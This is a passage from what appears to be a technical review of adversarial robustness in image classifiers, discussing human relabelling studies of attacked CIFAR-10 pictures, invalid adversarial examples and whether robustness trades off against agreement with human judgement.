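On CIFAR-10, networks have only recently become robust enough for attacks on them to produce real changes of class. In the relabelling study by Bartoldson and colleagues, the three people were on average 25 percentage points less accurate on the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the network than on the clean originals. The team counted a picture as still valid if at least two of the four judges (the three people and GPT-4) chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. The other 727 pictures were invalid.

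The three people were right on about 64% of the 2,629 pictures. Assuming they would also be right on all 7,371 pictures that the network classified correctly, the team estimated human accuracy on the whole attacked test set at 90.46%. Nobody tested that assumption, and the estimate rests on only three people, who knew the project. The team has since put 25 of the pictures online as the *Human Perception Robustness Quiz*, in which visitors label each attacked picture before its clean original.

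Leaving out the 727 invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. This correction can only raise the score, because the team looked for invalid pictures only among the network's errors. If an attack really changed a picture's class and the network kept the old label, the picture would still count as a success.

The training attacks can have the same effect. When Bartoldson and colleagues applied the weaker attack used in training to a test picture of a horse, the result looked like something between a horse and a dog. A network trained on such a picture would have to learn to call it a horse.

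*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes similar cases on CIFAR-100. Attacks within 8/255 on Fort's own defence turned a picture of a house into a road and one of a sea into a mountain, and a lecture audience mostly chose the new classes. The audience judged only these two pictures and chose from a short list of answers.

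Other attacks leave the class intact. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people classified photographs covered with geometric patterns and stayed above 93% accuracy at every difficulty level. A network that misclassifies those pictures makes sensitivity errors.

### When the trade-off binds

Whether a network has to choose between the two kinds of error depends on the input. The network can give the same answer for every change within the budget and still agree with people if the budget is smaller than ε*, but with a larger budget that answer must be wrong somewhere. The digits altered by hand suggest that ε* is below 0.4 for most MNIST digits. They don't give a reliable lower limit, because a failed attempt to change a digit's class doesn't prove that no such change exists.

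For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the trade-off so far seems to affect only a small share of pictures. The network and most people chose the same wrong class for about 284 of the invalid pictures, or 2.8% of the test set. Most of the other invalid pictures were ambiguous, with no clearly right answer. The real share could be larger, because the attacks searched for the network's errors rather than for changes that people would notice.

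Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that perfect robustness is impossible on this benchmark, but this is true only of a network that agrees with people. Suppose an attacker can turn 10% of the pictures into clear pictures of another class within the budget. A network that always agrees with people would score 90%. A network that kept its original answer everywhere within the budget would score 100% and miss all of those changes. CIFAR-10's classes are far enough apart for this second network to exist. Researchers have to ask people to label the altered pictures to distinguish it from the first.

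Robust accuracy also doesn't determine how a network classifies pictures outside the budget. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator and four robust ImageNet classifiers to make 1,008 pictures. For each picture, two of the four classifiers confidently chose different classes. Sixty people then chose between those two classes, and each classifier agreed with them about half the time. Every choice matched exactly one of the two classifiers, so the average agreement had to be close to 50%, but one classifier could have agreed with people much more often than the others, and none did.

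Seventeen other robust classifiers provide a fairer comparison because they were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among the seventeen, classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not tend to agree more with people.
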